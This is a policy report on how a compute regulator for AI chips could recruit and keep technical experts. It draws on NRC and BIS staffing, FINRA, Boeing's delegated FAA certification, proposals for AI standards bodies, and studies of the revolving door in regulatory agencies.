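Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that its enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked for enforcement to grow from 299 positions to 669, and for another $11.7 million and 38 positions for specialized engineers and technical experts. That is nearly ten new enforcement posts for each new technical one. The engineers would decide whether a product needs an export license. They would also appear as technical witnesses in criminal cases, according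 to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The technical request works out at $308,000 per post, but that presumably includes benefits, equipment and overheads, so the bureau could not necessarily offer that much in salary.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI safety institute, is much smaller. It had $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues. The think tank IFP puts its current operating budget at $15 million, which would not cover the hypothetical team of 50 at market pay. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

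The UK AI Security Institute says it has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office has more than 125 staff, but many are lawyers and policy officials because it also enforces the AI Act. Both bodies have disclosed much less than the NRC. Neither regularly publishes figures on departures, so outsiders cannot tell whether they keep the experts they recruit.

### Who left the NRC

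The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost 510 permanent employees and gained 59 between January 1, 2025 and April 19, 2026, according to its *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026). About two-thirds of the departures were retirements. The 510 include 112 people who took the administration's offer of paid leave followed by resignation. Many were senior managers or specialists with decades of experience, and some went to the nuclear industry.

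GAO's figures cover a longer period. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a post on a partisan website that defends the administration's changes, quotes them from GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September. The NRC's headcount fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. Attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year, is usually about 7 percent at the NRC, but it rose from 7.6 percent in fiscal 2024 to 12.4 percent in fiscal 2025. The NRC dismissed only four people, and by the spring of 2026 it was again hiring more people than it lost.

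Freedom Bunker argues that the NRC's staff losses did little harm because the agency is working faster. The NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months, though it had once expected such a review to take 36. Most of the NRC officials and outside parties GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or delays, and officials thought new working methods could save about 300 full-time positions. This is reasonable evidence that the agency had room to work more efficiently. But a faster approval does not show that reviewers examined the reactor as well as before, and GAO considered it too soon to judge whether the new methods make up for the lost staff.

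Commissioner Bradley Crowell is less confident. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes him telling senators in May that interns and fellows would replace the "very senior, most experienced" people who had left. The damage from losing them may appear only when a reviewer meets an unusual problem that a retired colleague would have recognized.

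### Paying above the scale

The oldest remedy is to exempt financial regulators from the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. After the savings-bank failures of the 1980s, Congress let the federal bank regulators set their own salaries and told them to keep pay comparable across their agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, gained similar authority in 2002. Some senior staff at these agencies now earn more than $250,000.

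Congress gave the SEC this power because the agency was losing staff. Congressional auditors reported in 2001 that about a third of its staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Turnover fell after the change, which is the best-known evidence that higher pay helps an agency keep staff. However, the technology boom ended at the same time, and law firms and banks recruited less eagerly. Without a similar agency whose pay stayed the same, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from pay.

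Higher pay does not always keep staff from leaving. SEC employees earned far more than most civil servants, but many left after the administration offered buyouts and ordered staff back to the office. In May 2025 the agency's workforce was about 15 percent smaller than it had been the previous autumn.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received its own pay powers in a provision of the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. The agency may directly appoint up to 210 "exceptionally well-qualified individuals" at a time to posts that meet a critical need. It may appoint another 20 people a year for terms of up to four years. For these recruits and existing staff in similar posts, the chairman can set pay without regard to the General Schedule, up to a higher cap of $209,600 in 2026. Hiring bonuses and bonuses for exceptional work can each reach $25,000. The appointment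 and pay powers expire in 2034, unless the commission certifies that it needs them until 2039.

The higher cap is only $12,400 above the ordinary one. In the hypothetical team, paying all 40 engineers and machine-learning experts $209,600 would cost about $1.3 million and close less than a tenth of the total gap. The raise might persuade a nuclear engineer to stay another year, but it is unlikely to persuade a chip designer.

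Departures from the NRC rose after the ADVANCE Act passed, but this does not prove that higher pay failed, because the agency seems to have planned to use its new pay powers sparingly. Exchange Monitor's *NRC forecasts up to $5.5M in ADVANCE Act pay increases* reports an expected cost of $2.3 million to $5.5 million over two years. Even the higher figure is only about $1,100 a year per employee, though the agency would have concentrated the money on fewer people. The government-wide resignation offers began a few months later and would have outweighed an effect of that size.

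The agency has also given retention payments to more staff, and its top career official told commissioners that these payments were running into legal limits on total pay. A House subcommittee has advanced the NRC Staff Pay Alignment Act. According to PolicySoup's *NRC Staff Pay Alignment Act*, the bill would let the chairman pay career executives up to 110 percent of the normal maximum, or about $251,000 at 2026 rates. That could help the agency keep managers, but it would do less for specialists who do not want to manage anyone.

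### Slow hiring and bad conditions

In exit surveys, departing NRC staff listed pay, stress and the loss of flexibility to work from home among their main reasons for leaving. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, drew on a workshop with former commissioners, managers and staff, and called for faster hiring and more recognition as well as better pay.

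Jennifer Anastasoff runs the Tech Talent Project, which helps governments recruit technologists. She told a conference in November that mission and working environment matter too, and that agencies lose candidates who are already willing to join, MeriTalk reports. Her test is whether an agency could hire an interested person within two months. About 11,000 technologists have told her organization that they would consider government work. NobleReach, a nonprofit that places young people in public service, had 250 applicants for the 20 places in its first group and 3,000 for its third.

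Judging by these numbers, many people want to work for the government, but most NobleReach applicants are at the start of their careers. A regulator cannot send a recent graduate alone to argue with Nvidia's firmware team. The UK AI Security Institute is better evidence that a government can hire senior experts, since it recruited its chief scientist from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer from OpenAI on civil-service pay with an allowance. For some experts, interesting work and early access to unreleased models evidently make up for much lower pay. It is much less certain that they would do so for dozens of people, or for staff whose job is to count chips.

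Hiring faster costs little. The NRC now takes an average of 53 days to hire someone from outside, which would pass Anastasoff's test, but the count stops when the candidate accepts, before security checks and notice periods. The agency shortened the process partly by automating some screening and removing duplicate steps. It is also advertising more technical jobs under direct hire, which lets managers skip parts of the normal competition.

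Direct hire saves time only if managers know how to use it. The NRC has wanted direct-hire authority since at least 2006, when the federal personnel office ruled that the standard version did not apply to its posts. The agency then created its own version. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 2023 audit found that staff and managers were confused about which rules governed it.

### Short terms and borrowed experts

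A fixed term suits people who would work for the government for two years but not for a whole career. The US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office launched in December 2025, recruits early-career technologists for fixed terms at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. According to FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent*, the Treasury has lost 33,000 staff since January 2025, including nearly 2,200 in IT management, and has relied heavily on the program. The NRC had selected two people through the program by May 2026.

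A two-year term may be too short for regulatory work. The NRC's graduate apprentices spend 18 months in training and rotations before they take a permanent post. If a compute regulator's recruits needed the same preparation, a two-year term would leave six months of useful work before they went back to industry, while the four-year terms in the ADVANCE Act would leave 30 months.

A regulator could also borrow experts from universities. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, an academic can work for a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension to four, while remaining on the university's payroll. The agency repays some or all of the salary, so it can get an expert who earns more than the federal cap. The National Science Foundation, which distributes research grants, has long relied on such people. Its inspector general calculated that in 2012 each one cost an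 average of about $36,000 a year more than a federal employee in the same job. That is much less than the gaps for chip architects and firmware engineers in the invented team. The law covers universities, nonprofits and other governments but not ordinary companies, so a regulator could not use it to borrow Nvidia's engineers. Many computer science professors do consult for industry, however, and a regulator would have to ask about that work.

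Several agencies could also share a pool of experts. BIS, CAISI and a compute regulator would all need firmware specialists, but perhaps none could keep ten of them busy all year. Some evidence suggests that a small visiting team can be effective. Federal health officials and the US Digital Service, a central team of technologists, helped four states with renewals of public health insurance. A study described by MeriTalk estimated that automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points compared with other states. Improving a state's software is very different from inspecting a company that does not want to cooperate, though the skills overlap.

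A shared pool of specialists has two drawbacks for a regulator's independence. The agency that runs the pool decides whose work comes first, so if that agency promotes chip exports, it could leave the compute regulator waiting. A pool is also easy to abolish. In March 2025 the administration closed 18F, a shared team of technologists that charged other agencies for its work, and every agency that relied on it lost its help at once. A compute regulator could borrow specialists for unusual cases, but it would need some of its own for routine ones.

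### Why fees alone do not close the gap

The NRC charges an ordinary applicant $337 an hour. At that rate, one employee's 1,481 hours of direct work a year cost the applicant about $499,000, which is enough to hire a well-paid chip engineer. The employee's salary and benefits account for about $228,000 of that on average. Doubling the hourly rate would not let the agency pay a specialist more than the legal salary cap.

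The same is true of staff numbers. In 2025 licensees were repaying most of the NRC's budget, but a government-wide hiring freeze, with exemptions for critical posts, still applied to the agency until the personnel office lifted it in January 2026. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the administration proposed funding 2,606 full-time posts for fiscal 2027, 7 percent fewer than before. That is still more than the 2,477 people who worked at the agency in June, so its budget had room for more staff than it had managed to keep.

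A law that funded a compute regulator through fees would therefore need to change the personnel rules too. It could let the regulator set technical salaries using a regular survey of pay at chip and cloud companies, excluding stock awards, and exempt fee-funded posts from hiring freezes. It would also have to avoid fixing the number of expert posts, or at least let the number grow with the registry. The ADVANCE Act's 210 posts may be enough for an agency of 2,500 people, but a similar proportion of a 200-person regulator would be 17 posts, and the hypothetical team has 40 specialists besides its auditors.

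Politicians may find the higher salaries harder to accept than the fee itself. Most members of Congress earn $174,000, so a firmware engineer's $260,000 salary would be easy to attack in a budget debate. Higher pay for the hypothetical team's 40 people outside machine learning would add only $2.1 million, about 2 percent of a $100 million budget. No salary that a legislature would plausibly approve comes close to market pay for the ten machine-learning experts, so the regulator would have to rely on people who want the work for other reasons, and expect many to leave after a few years.

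## Can industry-funded bodies or company employees do the regulator's work?

A regulator that cannot match industry pay could rely on experts it does not employ. An industry-funded body could write and enforce the rules, company employees could carry out checks on the regulator's behalf, or outside evaluators and auditors could work inside the companies. In the US, brokers' fees already fund the policing of brokers, and Boeing's engineers certify its aircraft on the regulator's behalf. Whether the public can trust such reviewers depends largely on who selects, pays and can dismiss them, and on how much of their work the regulator can check itself.

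### How FINRA oversees brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a not-for-profit company that oversees US brokers. It is a self-regulatory organization, a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for that industry, usually under a government agency. FINRA reports more than 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people. Federal law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels has to close or find another line of business.

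FINRA's members pay it fees based on their revenue, registered staff and trading. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a blog post that opposes the same arrangement for AI, quotes FINRA's 2024 accounts, which show $1.62 billion in operating revenue, including $958.8 million in regulatory fees from members, and a further $66 million in fines. FINRA's board appoints its chief executive, and governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it. No single firm can therefore choose or dismiss the examiners its fees help pay.

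The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. Smith (2026), who leads FINRA's complex investigations, told Congress that FINRA supports the SEC in overseeing brokers. The law professor Andrew Tuch told Le360, a Moroccan news site, that FINRA can design its own rules but the SEC must approve them. The SEC can also overturn FINRA's penalties and remove its directors for cause. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress expanded the SEC's control in 1975 after experience exposed gaps in self-regulators' work.

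FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, ran the Nasdaq stock market and also policed its dealers, and it failed badly at the policing. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers almost never quoted prices for many large Nasdaq stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had seen signs of the problem and not investigated properly, and the NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on oversight. The case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Ending the practice took outside researchers and a public agency with power over the NASD.

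FINRA still has critics. At a House hearing in March 2026, an investor advocate called its current rulebook rewrite a "path towards securities industry appeasement", and witnesses generally wanted stronger SEC oversight (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* (2026) reports that some lawmakers questioned whether FINRA had a right to exist, while FINRA was seeking friendlier relations with the industry. Political attacks give a self-regulator a reason to seek support from the member firms it regulates.

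### The 2026 proposals for AI

Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed a federally supervised AI self-regulator in April and that Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, brought the idea much wider attention on July 14 with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a US standards body that tests the most advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

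Under Hassabis's proposal, industry would provide most of the body's funding. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download. Hassabis does not say who would appoint the board. The companies would help develop the early tests, and the body would later write its own secret tests.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and it was unclear who would fund the regulator or what it would test. Fortune (2026) explained the SEC's role by calling it the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to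 self-regulators. That claim is overstated, because a 2005 law has the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervise a similar body that sets reliability standards for the power grid. Congress could also choose a supervisor other than the SEC for AI.

By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body of their own. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that OpenAI confirmed the work. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* adds that the talks were continuing with or without the Trump administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information, says the companies had first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.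 The companies then planned to open a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight.

As of early December, none of the three bodies appears to exist. Hassabis's version needs government backing, which it has not received. The Treasury-backed plan has not produced an order or a law, and Bessent's tone has changed. In September he told a House committee that large laboratories must not "have regulatory capture", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. The companies' own authority had a tentative name and candidates for chief executive in late September, but there is no reliable sign that it has opened. On December 2, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a FINRA for AI among ideas people had suggested.

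All three plans concern models, not chips. An industry-funded compute registry would need Nvidia's delivery records and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta as members. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly dismissed the recent warnings about AI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. A voluntary registry without Nvidia and Meta would miss a large share of the chips.

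### What industry money would buy

The best argument for an industry-funded body is that it can hire people a government agency cannot. Federal salary caps don't apply to private organizations, so it could pay market rates to the hypothetical team's ten machine-learning experts, who account for most of the pay gap.

Speed is the other attraction. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI develops faster than federal agencies can make rules, which often takes years. But supervision slows self-regulators too, since the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a proposed FINRA rule. The companies' planned authority could act faster because no agency would have to approve its rules, but this also means nobody could overrule it if it protected its founders.

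In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy criticize industry funding by comparing it to how credit-rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many top-rated bonds turned out to be very risky. A board with a majority of outsiders may not solve the problem, because outsiders can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

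They also doubt that the body would have enough access. AI companies currently give evaluators access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements covering both access and funding, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They also propose that only neutral funding pay for writing the standards, that industry pay for shared testing tools, and that public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations.

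This division would suit a compute regulator well. Companies could safely help pay for scanners and software that read chips' serial numbers, since every site would use the same equipment. They should not fund the people who decide what counts as an AI chip, because that decision determines which chips the registry covers.

Steele (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Steele accepts that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but rejects them as a replacement for public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart go further and want Congress to create a new expert agency.

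Aidan Gomez, who runs the competing Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Rivals that agree on when to release products risk breaking competition law, so even a private standards body may need legislation to protect it. A body with three founders could more easily write rules that suit all its members than FINRA could, because FINRA has thousands of members with conflicting interests.

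One advantage of a small membership is that members can put pressure on one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because they feared that another accident anywhere could close them all. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) recounts how the institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant down in 1987 after operators had slept on duty. The institute then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the top executives left. Peer pressure worked much better once a public regulator had closed the plant. AI companies might share the same fear of a disaster, but a cloud company would lose little if a rival miscounted its chips.

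### Separating the standards from the companies

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that an AI oversight body should be independent of government as well as industry. He reasons from *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June ruling on the president's power to dismiss regulators, that any new AI agency would answer to the White House. He describes the Treasury's plan as a self-regulator reporting to a Treasury official. In his view, AI companies already have safety procedures but lack an independent written standard and auditors to check that they followed it.

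His model is accounting. The accountancy profession created an international standards committee in 1973, which he calls a club for its first 25 years. The SEC refused to recognize its rules until the committee changed. In 2001 the board that writes the standards separated from the industry that paid for it. Its members became full-time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Securities regulators later gained a veto over who could oversee the board, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

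This history supports independent standards, but it also weakens his case against relying on government. The club reformed because a public regulator demanded it and withheld something the club wanted. No government has yet made such a demand of the AI companies. Outside pressure continued after the reform. In October 2008, under threat from the European Union, the international board rushed through a change that let banks avoid reporting some losses.

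Good standards also do not make auditors honest. A company normally chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist, although EY had approved its accounts for years. For part of that time, EY relied on documents from Wirecard and an intermediary instead of asking the bank directly. A chip auditor would make a similar mistake by accepting a spreadsheet of serial numbers without visiting the site to check the chips.

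AI companies' first commitments on auditing repeat this weakness. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a voluntary document agreed with the White House under which each company chooses its own external auditor, no one licenses the auditors, and a committee of the company's board reviews their reports. These auditors have the same reason to be lenient as those in Gujarat before the experiment, so a compute regulator that used them would need the power to license them and similar safeguards, including its own recounts.

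### Boeing employees who certify aircraft

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for binding AI rules modeled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). But the FAA lets the companies that build new aircraft do much of the work of checking them.

US law lets the FAA delegate inspections, tests and even the issuing of certificates to "a qualified private person", and take the power back at any time. For decades the FAA mainly appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, who dealt directly with the agency. Under a program created in 2005, a manufacturer can instead run a whole unit that acts for the FAA, and Boeing has had one since 2009. Boeing chose the unit's members, paid them and could dismiss them. About 45 FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees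 in the unit.

The FAA has a practical defense for delegating work to company employees. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. American airlines had also become extremely safe under delegation.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, faulty data from a single sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and management, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

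The committee found that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were under pressure from the company. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents reported potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some employees acting for the FAA also withheld information the agency needed. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to this.

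As a result, FAA officials knew too little about the software. Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016 to move part of the tail about four times as far and to work at low speeds. Key officials, including those who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, did not learn of the change in time. Boeing also had data showing that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator. The committee found no evidence that Boeing gave the FAA this data.

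A regulator's own experts can protect the public only if its managers back them. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their specialists after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the people large manufacturers choose for these roles and forbids interference with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its unit, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. FAA approval does little to protect employees from this pressure, because their salaries still depend on the company.

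### If cloud companies counted their own chips

A compute law could copy this arrangement by letting cloud companies appoint employees to certify registry entries. These employees would know the buildings well and cost the regulator almost nothing. But the company would pay them and could deny them promotion, while the regulator could at most withdraw their authority.

A chip count is much easier to check than the safety of an aircraft's software. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers of eight chips each, but has secretly sold 250 servers abroad. If inspectors check 150 servers picked at random from the declaration, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 150 are present is 0.98^150, or roughly 5 percent. A small team could carry out these checks in a few days.

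This sample would not reveal chips that the company had left off its declaration. To find those, inspectors have to choose racks in the building and look up their chips in the registry, and compare the total number of chips with sellers' records and electricity use. In either case, the regulator must choose what to inspect and keep the choice secret until the visit. Company employees can open the doors and read out serial numbers, but they should not pick the sample.

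Some questions about chips resemble aircraft certification. A company may register two data centers as separate sites and later connect them with a link fast enough to train one model across both. Its own engineers would decide whether the change was important enough to report, as Boeing's did with MCAS. The regulator would need a rule listing which changes require a new declaration, and at least a few network engineers who could recognize any the company missed.

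A sensible regulator would delegate routine counts and keep the difficult judgments. But a regulator short of experts is most tempted to delegate the questions nobody on its staff understands, since it already has auditors who can count. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated about a third of the 737 MAX certification plans to Boeing's unit and had delegated 87 percent by late 2016.

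The FAA was at least able to take back some of the work it had delegated. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final certificates for individual new MAX aircraft, and FAA inspectors issued them until September 2025, when the agency let Boeing issue some of them again. The FAA could do this because it still employed people who knew how to inspect a finished aircraft. A compute regulator that had never counted chips itself would get little use from its power to end delegation, because it would lack staff with that experience.

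### Outsiders with a desk in the building

On September 12, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. Such access would be a large improvement on usual practice. Gadinis notes that METR, an independent evaluator, had a month in the spring with unreleased models at four laboratories, unusually generous access for an outsider.

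The closest public equivalent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspector. Since 1978 the agency has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants, normally at least two at each site. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors a free office and the same access as regular employees. The rules also forbid staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived.

| Reviewer | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
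|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA examiner | FINRA | Brokers, through compulsory fees | FINRA |
| Boeing employee acting for the FAA | Boeing, with FAA approval since the 2020 law | Boeing | Boeing, or the FAA by withdrawing authority |
| NRC resident inspector | NRC | The Treasury, which the plant's owner reimburses | NRC |
| Evaluator inside an AI company | An outside organization that the company admits | Depends on the agreement | The evaluator's employer, or the company by ending access |
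| Auditor under the White House commitment | The AI company | Presumably the AI company | The AI company |

An embedded evaluator at an AI company may have similar access to a resident inspector at a plant, but the law requires the plant owner to admit the inspector, while the evaluator relies on the company's promise. The company might end that access for a good reason, such as a leak of trade secrets, or because it dislikes what the evaluator found, and outsiders could struggle to tell which. A law could require access, protect the evaluator's right to report to the regulator, and make the company justify any exclusion.

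Working alongside a company for years can also make an inspector sympathetic to it. The NRC normally moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years at one site, and it chooses their successors itself. Departing inspectors take detailed knowledge of the plant with them, and some families do not want to move. Gujarat's three-year limit for auditors did not stop false reports, so rotation is a weak protection when the company, rather than the regulator, chooses the next reviewer.

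Inspectors can miss a problem even when they are on site. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had developed over several years, while the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant.

A compute regulator could not station people at thousands of data centers. Even two resident inspectors at each of the 50 largest sites would cost $22.8 million a year, nearly a quarter of the $100 million budget used earlier. This assumes $228,000 per inspector, the average salary and benefits for the NRC's direct staff. It might be cheaper to place a few inspectors at each company's headquarters with access to the system that tracks its equipment. They could see every day which chips had arrived, moved or left, and travelling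 teams could check that the records matched the chips in the buildings. The resident inspectors should not know which sites those teams plan to visit, since inspectors sometimes leak such plans, as staff of the US audit regulator did to the accounting firm KPMG.

### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious use of outsiders in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators that could show they had a way to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete by finding better or cheaper methods. The government would measure their results and revoke the license of any that fell short.

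For a chip registry, the required result might be that no more than 0.5 percent of a company's chips are missing from its declaration. One private regulator might use sensors on power cables, another might scan serial numbers, and both could pay engineers market salaries. The proposal suits compute better than most AI risks, because a government can recount chips but cannot easily measure whether a private regulator has lowered the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

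Hadfield and Clark recognize that companies might capture the private regulators, and they rely on government licensing to prevent it. The risk is considerable because each company chooses and pays its regulator and can switch to another, much as American banks could change supervisors. A private regulator with only five large customers might get most of its income from one of them, and a government would hesitate to revoke its license if only two other firms could do the work.

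Assigning private regulators by lottery would remove the company's choice, but also much of the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. As a compromise, private regulators could compete for the government's approval instead of the companies'. The public regulator could recheck a sample of each one's work and assign more companies to the most accurate, similar to the bonus for accuracy in Gujarat. It could then employ fewer experts, but it would still need its own inspectors and a reliable measure of accuracy.

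### New York's donation-backed center

New York is trying another source of money. The Paypers reports that $55 million in donations and capital backs the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university. The center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state office that administers the RAISE Act to review companies' safety frameworks. The university employs the evaluators, so AI companies don't choose or dismiss them.

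A donation already received protects the center better than an annual fee would, because donors can't take it back over a report they dislike. They can still decline to give again, so the center should publish donors' names and refuse money from companies it may evaluate and from those companies' large shareholders. The center also faces political risk, because New York's governor appoints most of the state university's trustees.

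The ten machine-learning experts in the hypothetical team would cost $12 million a year at market rates, so the $55 million would pay them for about four and a half years if all of it went to salaries and none to computing power. Capital funding normally pays for buildings and equipment, so the amount available for salaries is probably much smaller. University salaries are lower, and the center can draw on students and professors, but companies recruit from the same group.

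The state office has only recently begun to hire, so it may depend heavily on the center at first. It will need at least a few technical staff of its own who can question the center's findings, repeat important tests and decide what to do when a company's experts disagree with the university's. If RAISE Act 2.0 becomes law, the office will also need people who can check how much computing power a company uses, which takes different skills from reviewing a safety framework.

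## Does the prospect of an industry job change how regulators behave?

An engineer at a compute regulator could probably earn more at one of the companies it inspects, and many engineers will eventually move to one. Until then, they have a reason to please those companies, but also a reason to become very good at inspecting, because companies pay for skill. Economists have looked for both effects among patent examiners, credit analysts, securities lawyers and bank supervisors, and have found some evidence of each.

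### Favors or skill

An official who wants to please a future employer might approve a doubtful product or drop an awkward inquiry, even without any agreement between them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) points out that the official may simply avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a job. Economists call this the "quid pro quo" or "rent-seeking" explanation. The rival "human capital" explanation is that companies want people who know the rules and can spot problems, so officials enforce the rules energetically to gain that knowledge and demonstrate it.

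*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che in which officials can spend their time building technical expertise or making contacts inside the agency that they could later use for lobbying. They choose whichever the industry pays more for. If that is expertise, they become better regulators before they leave, and enforcement costs the agency less. Suppose a cloud company would pay a former inspector an extra $80,000 a year for proven skill at detecting tampered firmware and $30,000 for having friends at the agency. An ambitious inspector would study firmware, but would cultivate senior colleagues instead if the figures were reversed.

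Che also considered a case in which officials learn nothing at the agency that industry values. Companies cannot observe ability directly, so they judge officials by their enforcement records. The prospect of a better job therefore makes officials work harder to build good records. The most able officials then leave, but the agency still benefits from allowing this because of the extra work they did beforehand.

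Both explanations predict that officials will leave for industry, so counting departures cannot show which is right. A better test compares how the same official treats a future employer and other companies. Timing also helps, because leniency aimed at getting a job should increase when companies are hiring. Researchers also need evidence of whether the decisions were correct, since a company may win more approvals just because its products are better. Ideally, they would also see the cases that officials chose not to open, but agencies rarely publish those.

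### Patent examiners and their next employers

Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of the US Patent and Trademark Office comes closest to this ideal. Inventors usually hire a law firm to apply for a patent, and these firms also recruit the office's examiners. The office sends each application to a specialist group, which assigns it to an examiner more or less at random, so examiners cannot choose easy applications from firms they like. A supervisor must approve the examiner's decision, but this is mostly a formality.

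The study covers more than a million patent applications from late 2001 to the end of 2015. Patent examiners who later joined a law firm granted that firm 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents than they granted other firms, or roughly 9 to 12 extra patents per 100 applications. They also granted 6 to 11 percent more patents to other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, presumably because they might have sought jobs there too.

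The timing fits the quid pro quo explanation. In years of strong private-sector job growth, future employers received about 16 extra patents per 100 applications, compared with about 7 in weak years. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, and they tended to find jobs near those universities. Examiners who stayed showed no such preference. These patterns make it less likely that examiners received good applications from a firm and then decided to work there.

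The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Other inventors' patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often, and citations are a common but rough measure of quality. Examiners normally make applicants narrow their claims by adding qualifying language, which lengthens the shortest independent claim by about 65 words. They required 12 to 14 fewer added words from their future employers.

Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6 to 9 percent more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. The examiners most likely to favor a future employer may therefore have been better at the rest of their work. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that restricting examiners' later jobs could discourage talented people from joining the patent office or working hard there.

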